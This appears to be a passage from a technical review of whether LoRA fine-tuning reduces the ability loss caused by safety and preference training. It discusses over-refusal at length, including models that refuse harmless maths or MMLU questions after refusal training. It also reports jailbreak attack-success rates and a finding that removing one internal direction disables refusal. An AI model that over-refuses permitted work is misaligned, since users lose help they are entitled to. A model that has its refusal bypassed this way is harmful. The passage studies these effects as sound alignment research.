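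$$V_\Delta^{\top} V_0 \approx 0,$$

an input x splits into a part x₀ along the old directions and a part x_Δ along the new ones. The old weights barely respond to x_Δ, and the update barely responds to x₀, which leaves

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x \approx W_0 x_0 + \Delta W x_\Delta .$$

The old abilities then work on one part of the input as before, while safety works on the other.

To test this, Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input directions of each original weight matrix and of its update, and recorded the highest of the 64 cosine similarities between them. The five highest values in each model were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were also larger than full fine-tuning's in most layers, so LoRA did not spare old abilities simply by changing the weights less. Adapters trained on 4,000 examples of finance or code overlapped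 more with the original directions than the safety adapter did, and lowered general performance more.

The argument has a gap, though. A square matrix of full rank responds to every input direction, so no update can be at right angles to all of them. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, the eight strongest directions leave 4,088 others. The small matrix from the first section, whose strongest direction is the horizontal one, shows why these matter. Add an update that reads only the vertical direction and writes a 5 into the horizontal one:

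$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update is orthogonal to the strongest input direction, so the input (1, 0) still maps to (3, 0). But the input (0, 1), which used to map to itself, now maps to (5, 1).

Chance alone would also produce low similarity. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. The highest of 64 such values would be around 0.04, and the highest across the 200 or so matrices of a model this size would be around 0.06. LoRA's figures of up to 0.1 are not far above that, so they give little reason to think that LoRA avoids the old directions. The figure of 0.4 for full fine-tuning is far above chance, which suggests that full fine-tuning changes how the model handles some of the directions its weights respond to most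 strongly.

This only appears to conflict with the finding by Shuttleworth and colleagues that intruder dimensions, new directions unlike any of the old ones, accompany more forgetting. The two studies measure different things. Mou and colleagues look at the direction of the update regardless of its strength, whereas an intruder has to be among the strongest directions of the combined matrix. Xie and Alanwar's concentrated random updates produced intruders, even though a random direction would easily pass the orthogonality test. So an update orthogonal to the old weights may do little harm while it is weak and a lot once it is strong. Mou and colleagues trained on about 4,000 examples at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. This may have kept their updates weak, but they did not count intruders.

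Whether an update disturbs an old ability depends on the inputs that the ability uses. If those inputs have no component along V_Δ, the update leaves their outputs unchanged, whatever the singular vectors of W₀ are. A second measurement by Mou and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They measured how much training changed the model's internal activity on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. LoRA shifted the activity less than full fine-tuning did on ordinary requests, and more on jailbreaks. This is good evidence that LoRA's changes were better targeted, but it doesn't show that the low rank was responsible.

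Xue and Mirzasoleiman also looked for orthogonality and found a much smaller contrast. In their model with 14 billion weights, LoRA's updates overlapped with the original weights slightly less than full fine-tuning's did in most types of matrix. They then tried to reduce the overlap further. Adding a penalty during training made no significant difference. After training, they removed the part of the update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights, on both the input and the output side. This lowered the safety scores, so some of what made the model refuse must have been in the overlap, and they had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate. The trade-off improved on mathematics and science questions, improved slightly on one coding test and worsened slightly on another. If orthogonality were the main reason LoRA spares reasoning, enforcing it should probably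 have helped more.

### Tasks that share hidden units

Linear regression has no hidden units, the intermediate features that a neural network computes and can reuse for several tasks. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) solves a model with hidden units. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) solves a model with an attention layer, but mainly studies how well a rank-one adapter learns the new task.

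Marchetta and colleagues train a network with ten hidden units to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with five. They then freeze its first layer, add an adapter to that layer, and train the network to imitate a second teacher. Each task has its own output layer, and the first task's output layer stays frozen, so any forgetting comes from changes to the shared hidden units. When the number of inputs is very large, a small set of equations describes the average course of training exactly. The researchers compare methods once each has improved by the same amount on the second task.

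Whether LoRA forgets less depends on how far the first stage of training has gone. Early on, every hidden unit responds to a blend of the first teacher's features, and LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. Stopping full fine-tuning early therefore can't fully substitute for LoRA in this model, though it can in the linear one. After much longer training, the network specialises, so that individual units match individual features of the teacher. LoRA then forgets as much as full fine-tuning, because both methods rewrite the specialised units. Marchetta and colleagues think the earlier stage is more relevant in practice, since developers tend to stop training once performance is good enough. It isn't clear which stage a large language model resembles.

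Their favourable result also depends on reversing LoRA's usual initialisation, so that A rather than B begins at zero. They report that the usual choice led to catastrophic forgetting in their model, because the early updates then pass through random directions. This makes their result harder to apply to most of the experiments on language models, which use standard LoRA.

In the model, learning an unrelated task can also cause forgetting. Before specialisation, forgetting is worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, which share features but use them differently. After specialisation, it is worst for tasks with completely unrelated features. The network reuses the same hidden units for the second task, and it retains less of the first when the two have less in common. Two tasks can therefore have signals at right angles, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume, and still interfere with each other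 because they use the same units.

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, also reports more forgetting between dissimilar tasks. He fits the formula

$$F = a\,\sin^2\theta + b$$

where F is forgetting, θ is the smallest angle between the directions in which the two tasks push the weights, and a and b are fitted constants. The formula fits artificial tasks almost perfectly, but on a real sequence of image tasks the simple correlation between angle and forgetting had the opposite sign, which Steele attributes to differences in difficulty. His derivation doesn't explain the formula either. It shows the direct interference vanishing at right angles and leaves a remainder that depends on the size of the update, not on the angle. I would treat this as weak evidence about similarity.

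Marchetta and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about rank as Xue and Mirzasoleiman. Performance on the second task improves until the adapter's rank reaches about five, the number of features in the new teacher, and then levels off, while forgetting keeps increasing with rank. The idea that surplus rank does harm is more plausible because it holds in two such different models. But Mou and colleagues found only a slight effect of rank in their safety training, and in the opposite direction. Very small ranks reduced general performance somewhat more, and very large ones weakened the safety gains.

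Marchetta and colleagues also tested whether direction matters when the rank is fixed. They froze the five hidden units that contributed most to the first task and let the adapter change only the other five. This caused much less forgetting than ordinary LoRA, with similar learning. Freezing five random units helped less, and freezing the five least important caused more forgetting than ordinary LoRA, because the whole update then fell on the five most important. Protecting important units had similar benefits in ResNet-18, an image classifier that first learned 50 classes and then ten more. In that network, the share of ordinary LoRA's update that fell on the most important channels was at chance level for every rank they tried. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) takes a similar approach, estimating which parameters matter most for old abilities and penalising changes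 to them during LoRA training.

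## Experiments on safety training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested LoRA in the safety training of reasoning models, and Mou and colleagues tested it on ordinary chat models. Both groups found that the models lost little ability when trained this way. These two studies are the most direct evidence that LoRA lowers the alignment tax. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the researchers trained the fully fine-tuned models they used for comparison, and on which abilities those models had actually lost.

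### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Training a model to do this makes it better at mathematics but can also undo earlier safety training, so developers have to teach it to refuse harmful requests again. Huang and colleagues found that this second round of safety training reduces the model's reasoning ability, and they named the loss the safety tax.

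Huang and colleagues' main example was s1.1-32B, which its developers made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on one of two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, every response is the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each response begins with long reasoning about the request. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500, and the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

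| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

After training with DirectRefusal, the model did worse on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain reduced the model's reasoning ability much less, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training with DirectRefusal.

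Researchers don't all define "safety tax" the same way. *SAVeR²* counts only reduced reasoning ability, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes any loss of general performance, such as worse code completion or conversation.

The wording of the refusals strongly affects the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* repeats the DirectRefusal experiment on the smaller s1.1-7B, again with full fine-tuning, and reports that average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the thoughts and refusals in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe responses was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Much of the tax that LoRA is meant to remove therefore comes from this particular dataset, and full fine-tuning on better data avoids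 it.

### Rank-one adapters on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal with LoRA on three open models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Two were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and the third was a Llama model with 8 billion. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data. LoRA ran for ten, with r = 1 and adapters on the feed-forward matrices only. The researchers tested safety and reasoning after every pass, so each run gave several combinations of the two.

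The safety tests used harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the responses. The reasoning tests were AIME, GPQA and the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, with scores averaged over eight attempts at each question. LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, while full fine-tuning reduced it much more. LoRA slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's scores on both coding tests and the Llama model's score on AIME, but slightly raised the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores.

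They then varied the adapter on the 14-billion model to see how little of it they needed:

- A rank of one gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.
- Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference.
- The feed-forward part of each layer has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projection worked as well as adapting all three, and better on the coding tests. Adapting only the down projection was clearly worse.
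- The model has 48 layers. Adapting only layers 17 to 32 did as well as adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on code. Groups of 16 layers nearer the start or the end gave worse trade-offs.

The result for layers fits earlier work that found the directions for harmfulness and refusal mostly in a model's middle layers. The result for rank fits the theory that surplus rank does harm, but the scaling may also have contributed. Xue and Mirzasoleiman set α to 16 for these models, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that high-rank adapters forget more when α stays fixed as the rank rises. All these comparisons come from a single model, so a developer with a different one would have to repeat them.

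The safety tests contained plainly worded harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because they think those need defences beyond fine-tuning. Their finding of equal safety therefore doesn't cover resistance to jailbreaks, which developers also want from safety training and which is harder to achieve.

In one experiment, LoRA did not give a useful trade-off between safety and ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They then measured its remaining ability with three language tests: COPA (picking a likely cause or effect), MultiRC (questions about a passage) and CB (judging whether a text commits its writer to a claim). They attribute the result to the lower dimension that they assume for instruction following. But the model is also less than a quarter of the size of the smallest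 reasoning model they tested, and the tests are quite different from those for the reasoning models. If instruction following were fragile in general, LoRA should also fail on larger chat models.

### Chat models and jailbreaks

Mou and colleagues tested such models and found that LoRA worked well. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. Because developers usually mix ordinary data into safety training to protect other abilities, they also ran full fine-tuning with 12,000 general instructions from OpenOrca added, while LoRA used only the safety data.

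The table gives their results for refusal training. Attack success is the share of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak that drew an unsafe response, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Attack success | MATH-500 | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 40.05% | 71.2% | 70.43% | 80.94% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 60.4% | 67.22% | 79.69% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 61.4% | 68.84% | 79.94% |
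| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 70.2% | 69.47% | 81.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 18.30% | 45.8% | 54.48% | 68.63% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.34% | 66.28% |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 42.0% | 63.41% | 64.63% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.49% | 68.40% |
| Mistral-7B before training | 56.70% | 10.0% | 56.81% | 40.24% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00% | 0.4% | 6.25% | 38.96% |
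| Full, mixed data | 29.35% | 14.4% | 55.50% | 39.85% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.15% | 12.6% | 53.36% | 40.21% |

On Llama, LoRA blocked almost as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning on the same data and kept 13 more points on MATH-500. It therefore lowered the tax for nearly the same amount of alignment. On Qwen, LoRA let through 7.80% of the jailbreaks, compared with 0.05% for full fine-tuning, so part of its advantage in mathematics could come from having learned less from the safety training.

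The comparison with mixed-data training is more impressive. LoRA was safer on all three models, by 8 to 22 points. It also scored higher on MATH-500 for Qwen and Llama, and was within about two points on MATH-500 and MMLU for Mistral. Mou and colleagues tried other mixtures for full fine-tuning on Qwen and Llama, with 4,000 to 20,000 OpenOrca examples or with two other general datasets. The mixtures that preserved more ability produced less safe models, so adding data mostly traded safety for ability.

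LoRA still lowered Mistral's average MT-Bench score for conversation from 6.55 to 6.20 out of 10, and its MMLU score by over three points. In a further test on Qwen2.5-14B, LoRA reduced attack success from 29.55% to 6.10% and the MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 71.0%. Full fine-tuning on safety data reduced attack success to 0.10%, but it also reduced the MATH-500 score to 59.4%. The best adapter for this model had r = 16, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman found r = 1 sufficient on a reasoning model of the same size. Resisting jailbreaks may take more capacity than refusing direct requests, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

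LoRA worked less well with DPO, for which Mou and colleagues paired a safe response with an unsafe one for each prompt. Each cell in the next table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, then accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Full, safety data only | Full, mixed data | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% / 66.4% | 29.95% / 69.2% | 29.40% / 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.45% / 45.8% | 21.15% / 47.4% | 11.15% / 46.2% |
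| Mistral-7B | 0.05% / 0.6% | 37.20% / 11.4% | 40.00% / 11.8% |

LoRA kept more ability than full fine-tuning on the same data, but it gained less safety on every model. Compared with full fine-tuning on mixed data, LoRA was safer on Llama and less safe on Mistral. On Qwen, the two were about equal on WildJailbreak, but LoRA did somewhat worse on two other jailbreak tests. In these experiments LoRA looks more like a way to train less, but they used a low learning rate for LoRA, and a higher one might have taught the model more.

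Developers often find new jailbreaks after a model's release and have to train it again. To imitate this, Mou and colleagues divided the 15 types of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and added one group at a time. With LoRA and refusal training, attack success on Llama fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%. The MATH-500 score ended where it had started, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point. This is encouraging because Shuttleworth and colleagues found that merged adapters can forget faster than full fine-tuning over six different tasks. But Mou and colleagues' three rounds all taught the same kind of behaviour, which may cause less interference than learning different tasks. Their comparison model was also trained with both full fine-tuning and DPO, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of refusal training.

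### Lost ability or too many refusals

A model that refuses too readily may also refuse a mathematics problem, and the test will mark the refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose the model refuses a share q of harmless questions, and would answer a share a of the rest correctly. Its score is then

$$\text{score} = (1-q)\,a.$$

The score can fall because the model has lost ability (lower a) or because it over-refuses (higher q). Training only on harmful requests encourages over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly.

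Llama's drop on MMLU in Mou and colleagues' results, from 54.48% to 9.34% under full fine-tuning, is probably of this second kind. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything but still named a letter would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, so refusals scored zero, as did correct answers that began with an introductory sentence. They also read the responses and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. If Llama knew as much as before, refusing 83% of the questions or answering them in the wrong format would explain the whole drop.

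Other scores support this reading. After full fine-tuning with DPO, Llama scored only 11.83% on MMLU, yet its MATH-500 score did not change and its conversation score barely did. If refusals or format caused the MMLU drop, this model had a better trade-off than the LoRA model, with fewer successful jailbreaks and almost the same MATH-500 score. Adding general instructions to refusal training raised Llama's MMLU score to 63.41%, nine points above the original model's. The model probably hadn't learned that much from 12,000 examples, so format must have lowered the original model's score too. Refusal training reduced Mistral's MATH-500 score to almost nothing, but the model still wrote programs about as well as before.

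Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the same problem in their coding tests. The standard test software begins each of the model's responses with a phrase announcing a Python script. They removed this phrase because it kept reasoning models from thinking first and made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it "would otherwise often refuse to answer". They suspect the phrase explains why an earlier study found high coding scores after full fine-tuning. If so, the fully fine-tuned model could still program, and refusals account for part of the gap between it and the LoRA model on HumanEval and MBPP.

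In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) show that safety training can make a model refuse many harmless requests with little change in its general abilities. They trained Gemma2-2B to refuse harmful requests, with a second term in the training loss that kept its responses to harmless requests close to the original model's. Without this term, the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% when the term had its highest weight. Its average accuracy on six general tests was nearly the same in both cases, at 60.0% and 60.5%.

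Refusing a mathematics problem is no more useful to the user than answering it wrongly, so over-refusal is still part of the alignment tax. But developers can often reduce over-refusal by also training on harmless requests, while overwritten reasoning ability may be much harder to recover. Over-refusal also changes the likely explanation of LoRA's success, because a model trained with LoRA may have learned to refuse more selectively without LoRA protecting the weights used for reasoning any better than full fine-tuning does.

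The three main studies can't settle this because none reports how often each model refused harmless questions. Mou and colleagues noticed the refusals only by reading responses, and Huang and colleagues didn't test for them. XSTest, a standard test for such refusals, consists of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

LoRA doesn't seem to prevent over-refusal by itself. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) and *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) both use LoRA with r = 8 for safety training and propose ways to reduce over-refusal. Neither compares over-refusal between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

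*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) makes that comparison for safety classifiers, models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. In three of four designs, the LoRA version wrongly flagged more harmless prompts than the fully fine-tuned one, with rates of 66.0% against 45.7% in the clearest case. In the fourth, it flagged fewer, 29.1% against 34.2%. The standard deviation between repeated runs ranged from about 9 to 20 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Classifiers also work differently from chat models, but if over-refusal in chat models varies this much between runs, one run per method can't show which method causes more of it.

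### Learning rates and stopping points

Earlier experiments on mathematics and code showed that LoRA's advantage can disappear when full fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate or stops sooner. The safety experiments only partly test this.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, as did Huang and colleagues. Because LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, a shared rate is likely to be low for LoRA, high for full fine-tuning, or both. Mou and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, after finding that high rates made full fine-tuning forget catastrophically and low rates made LoRA learn slowly. This is a fairer comparison, and LoRA still did better in refusal training. However, they report only one rate and one stopping point per method, so full fine-tuning with a lower rate or an earlier stop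 might have matched LoRA on Qwen, where LoRA had learned less.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared stopping points only at the end of each pass through the data, and by the end of the first pass the model has already trained on all the refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that as few as ten examples can be enough to produce effective refusals in a reasoning model. A fully fine-tuned model may therefore learn to refuse early in the first pass and lose most of its reasoning ability during the rest of that pass, as the linear model also predicts. The comparison thus leaves out models stopped early in the first pass, which are the most likely to match LoRA.

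A better test would train the same model with several learning rates for each method, save it many times during the first pass through the data, and measure both its reasoning and how often it refuses harmless questions. This would require no new methods, and the datasets are small enough that it would need only modest computing.

### Fail-closed alignment

Refusing a plainly worded request is easy to learn, so LoRA might do worse on a harder kind of safety training. Coalson and Hong provide a test of this. In four chat models, they found that removing a single direction from the model's internal activity was enough to stop it refusing, and that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened that direction. They wanted refusal to be fail-closed, an engineering term for a system that defaults to the safe option when part of it breaks. Their method gives the model several independent ways to refuse:

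1. Find a direction in the model's activity that controls refusal.
2. Remove this direction, along with any found in earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse without them, with a penalty on KL divergence to keep its responses to harmless requests close to the original's.
4. Repeat for ten rounds in total.

With full fine-tuning, this cut the average success rate of the six jailbreaks from 10.9% to 0.5% on Llama3-8B and from 47.5% to 4.6% on Gemma2-9B. Coalson and Hong then repeated the training with LoRA, using r = 128 and adapters on all linear layers, which comes to about 5% of the parameters. Average attack success on four of the jailbreaks and accuracy on general tests both stayed within about 0.6 points of full fine-tuning.

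Models trained with LoRA also refused fewer harmless requests. Compliance rose from 95.2% to 97.2% on Llama and from 86.1% to 94.4% on Gemma. These figures appear to be averages of two sets of prompts, one of which contains only 50 questions from XSTest. Most of the gain on Gemma could therefore come from seven or eight more XSTest answers, and the gain on Llama from two. These results fit the idea that LoRA teaches models to refuse more selectively, but the evidence is weak.

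The experiment provides better evidence about how well LoRA learns than about whether it reduces the alignment tax. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's general accuracy by only 0.2 points and Gemma's by 0.4, because the KL penalty and the harmless examples already protected the models' abilities, so LoRA had almost no loss to prevent. The experiment does show that LoRA can learn a demanding form of refusal as well as full fine-tuning can, at least at a rank far above the one that Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommend.

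Coalson and Hong also trained Qwen2.5-14B, using LoRA alone. Average attack success fell from 28.5% to 1.1%, accuracy on general tests fell from 68.4% to 68.0%, and compliance on the XSTest questions rose from 94% to 96%. None of these groups tried LoRA on a model with more than 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how much LoRA would have reduced the safety tax that Huang and colleagues measured on 32-billion-weight models.

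## Experiments on preference training and factual accuracy

Alignment training can also damage factual accuracy, and users often can't tell when it has. The safety experiments provide little evidence about this, because refusals and answer format probably caused most of the drop in MMLU accuracy. Better evidence comes from open-ended questions, where researchers check each claim in a model's answer.

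### Reinforcement learning on AlpacaFarm

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) is an early test of whether LoRA reduces the loss of factual accuracy from alignment. Sun and colleagues used LLaMA 7B and AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF experiments. AlpacaFarm's developers had already fine-tuned the model on 10,000 demonstrations and trained a reward model on human preferences. Sun and colleagues ran only the last stage, reinforcement learning on 20,000 instructions, using adapters with r = 8 on the attention matrices. They didn't have the eight GPUs needed for full fine-tuning, so they compared their models with a fully fine-tuned one that AlpacaFarm's developers had released.

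The experiments measured learning by win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which language-model judges preferred the model's answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They measured factual accuracy with FActScore, for which the model writes biographies of 183 people. Software splits each biography into short statements and checks them against retrieved text, and the score is the share that the text supports.

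| Model | Win rate | Supported statements | Statements per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

At about the same win rate, the fully fine-tuned model lost 5.2 points of factual accuracy and the LoRA model lost 0.3. LoRA may not explain all of this difference, because the two models come from different training runs. Sun and colleagues trained for 100 steps, while the released model had trained for the equivalent of 40. They also give no margin of error for the factual scores, and with 183 biographies a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

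The fully fine-tuned model also wrote the longest biographies, and a model that writes more about an obscure person usually makes more errors, but length doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If accuracy fell in proportion to added length, the LoRA model without a penalty would have lost about four points, and it lost only 1.3. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 13 supported statements per biography for both models, and about 21 unsupported statements for LoRA and 24 for full fine-tuning.

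Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA already acts as a regulariser, because it freezes most of the weights. Yet without the penalty, the KL divergence between the model's output and the original's was about six times as large after 180 steps. The low rank therefore didn't keep the model's behaviour close to the original's, but the drift did little harm to the win rate over a run of this length. Sun and colleagues note that testing their explanation would require full fine-tuning without the penalty, which they lacked the resources to run.

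### How each method changes a response

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, looked more closely at what the two methods change. They fine-tuned models including Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on instruction datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples. To compare a fine-tuned model with the original, they used a method from earlier work:

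1. The fine-tuned model writes a response, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the original model receives the same instruction and the response so far.
3. The researchers check how highly the original model ranks the token that the fine-tuned model chose. They call the token unshifted if it ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.
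4. They also measure the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that position.

After LoRA training, the model usually chose the same token that the original model would have chosen. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, and the tokens that changed were mostly openings such as "However" and style words such as "typically". Full fine-tuning changed the predictions much more, and throughout the sentence. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin a response, and that the rest comes from what the model already knew.

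GPT-4 then scored answers to 800 prompts. A LoRA model trained on only 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality and helpfulness than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general instructions beat a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. More data didn't noticeably improve the LoRA models.

The fully fine-tuned models often copied their mistakes from the training data. Four human experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers, and about 72% of these phrases also appeared in the instruction dataset. For example, when asked for the largest and shortest words in English, one model drew parts of its answer from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts traced 87% of a sample of 1,000 invented phrases from these models to training examples about a related concept,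 compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. These percentages describe where the errors came from, not how many each model made.

The main weakness of the comparison is that both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is low for LoRA and, combined with r = 8, may have produced models that learned little beyond style. Biderman and colleagues trained on the same collection of 326,000 examples, and their adapter with r = 256 learned as much mathematics as full fine-tuning. So light training, more than LoRA itself, probably explains why the changes were limited to openings and style.

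Full fine-tuning doesn't always give worse answers. Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF and far more resources, scored higher than every model that Ghosh and colleagues trained.

### Three routes to factual error

Alignment training can make a model less accurate in at least three ways:

- **Disturbed knowledge:** the training changes weights that store facts, so the model gets wrong what it used to get right.
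- **Learned guessing:** the training responses contain facts the model doesn't know, which teaches it to make claims without knowing whether they are true.
- **Rewards for length or confidence:** raters or a reward model prefer detailed, confident answers, so the model adds claims it is less sure of.

Limiting the rank restricts how the weights can change. This seems most likely to help where training disturbs the model's existing knowledge, since the training responses and the reward don't depend on the rank.

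### Disturbed knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how learning new facts affects a model's recall of old ones. They trained Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before training, they asked the model each question repeatedly with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data.

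The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them its accuracy on other questions fell. The relationship was close to linear:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here N is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores about 36.4%.

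Stopping early avoided most of this harm. In the most extreme case, every training fact was unknown to the model. When training stopped at its best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always got right before training. After 50 passes, it answered only 55.8%. A developer can therefore protect old facts by training for less time, without changing the method.

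Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and included LoRA among the methods. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before training. With full fine-tuning, accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. With LoRA, which they tried at several ranks, final accuracy was between 78% and 84%. Penalizing KL divergence from an early snapshot of the model kept accuracy at 91%, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

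This is direct evidence that a low rank gives little protection to stored facts when the model learns new ones. Kaplan and colleagues' explanation suggests why. They describe the model's knowledge as a memory that links a vector for each subject, its key, to a direction for the answer. One training step on a new fact adds a rank-one matrix to this memory. For a subject the model already knows, the step changes the score of a possible answer y by

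$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, u_y is the direction for answer y, u_a is the direction for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes it towards placing Milan in Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Since each such change already has rank one, a rank limit doesn't rule it out.

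To test the role of overlap, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places that had either realistic names or random identifiers. After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with identifiers. After a million facts, the drop was 39 points with realistic names and at most four with identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither the number of facts nor the practice of answering questions can explain the difference.

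The choice of layers may matter more than rank. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention matrices of the 1.5-billion-weight model, without limiting rank. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% of the old ones. In models with seven and eight billion weights, training all the attention matrices no longer protected old facts, although training just one type did. Sun and colleagues put their adapters on four types of attention matrix in a model of that size, so their choice of layers may explain part of their result, but probably not all of it.

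Ordinary instruction data seems to do less damage than a list of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues fully fine-tuned the smaller model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and its accuracy on old facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. Training only the attention matrices raised accuracy to 86.0% but improved answer quality somewhat less, with a preference rate of 47.2%, compared with 50.5% for full fine-tuning.

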